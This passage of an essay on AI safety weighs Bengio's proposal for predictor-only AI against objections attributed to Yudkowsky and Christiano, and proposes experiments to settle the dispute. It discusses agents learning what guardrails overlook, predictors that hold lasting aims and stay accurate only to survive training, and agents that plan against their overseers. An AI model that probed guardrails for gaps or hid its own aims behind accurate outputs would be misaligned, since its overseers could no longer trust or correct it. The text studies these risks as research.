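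A guardrail has a related weakness. If it misses one harmful proposal in a thousand, and an agent makes 2,000 different harmful proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is about 86%, assuming the misses are independent. An agent that learns what the guardrail overlooks would need far fewer proposals. The guardrail would have to know about every danger the agent knows about, as Christiano's informed overseer would.

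A predictor might also contain an agent. To predict a brilliant general's next move, a system has to work out what the general would do, and the natural way to do that is to plan the campaign. Yudkowsky made this point about the hope of getting by with AI that only predicts text. He said that predicting text well requires the abilities of an agent if agents wrote the text. The planning inside such a predictor serves the general's ends and affects the world only through an accurate forecast, so the predictor doesn't yet have aims of its own. But if someone asked it for a superintelligent schemer's next message, it would produce one that a schemer might have written.

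The more worrying case is a predictor that has a lasting aim and gives accurate answers because accuracy lets it survive training. Consequence-invariance removes the reward for influencing the world, but such a predictor would have the same loss as an honest one, like the networks in Christiano's warehouse. Bengio's argument therefore depends on dangerous predictors being rare or hard for training to find, not merely unrewarded.

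More than three years before Bengio's proposal, Yudkowsky assessed a similar idea. He told Ngo that an AI that does science only on observations it had no part in causing would be more dangerous than one that does mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than an active scientist. He added that training might still produce an active scientist because that was a simple solution. He also said that a planner concerned only with hypothetical cases would need a special internal structure, which gradient descent might not produce even if the loss had that structure. He accepted that such designs could be somewhat safer, but his main objection was that he could think of nothing they could do that would stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI.

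### Evidence that would favour each side

A fair test would compare two models with the same data and computing power. Developers would train one to get results and the other only to predict, on data that its answers couldn't affect. Both would then design experiments in areas new to science, with a simple program ranking the options for the predictor. Laboratories would run the experiments that looked safe. If the predictor did nearly as well at nearly the same cost, this would be strong evidence that capability can be separated from intention. If it fell far behind and the gap closed only when it trained on the results of its own choices, MIRI's researchers would have a much better case.

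Researchers could also look for signs that a predictor had acquired an aim. They could let people act on its forecasts in some tests but not in others, and check whether the forecasts became self-fulfilling when the predictor could tell that someone would read them. Its training would never have rewarded self-fulfilling forecasts. If they appeared anyway, and more often in larger models, a predictor would be much less safe than Bengio hopes. Tools for examining networks might provide more direct evidence. Researchers could try to find and remove the part of an agent that plans against its overseers. If the agent could still design good experiments, the two abilities would be separable in at least one case. If it lost both abilities, that would suggest they share the same machinery.

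Another experiment would measure how much extra training it takes to turn a good predictor into a good agent. Yudkowsky would expect it to take very little. That result would matter a lot to anyone worried about theft or misuse. Christiano and Bengio could still accept it, since a predictor can be easy to turn into an agent without already being one.

How much any of these results proved would depend on how hard the tasks were. Yudkowsky thought that an AI trained on subjects like mathematics to about the level of a village idiot would probably not destroy the world, and was more concerned about the level of Einstein. Both sides would therefore expect a modest predictor to succeed. Repeating the comparison on progressively harder tasks would be more informative, because the predictor should fall further and further behind the agent if abilities and intentions do come as a package.
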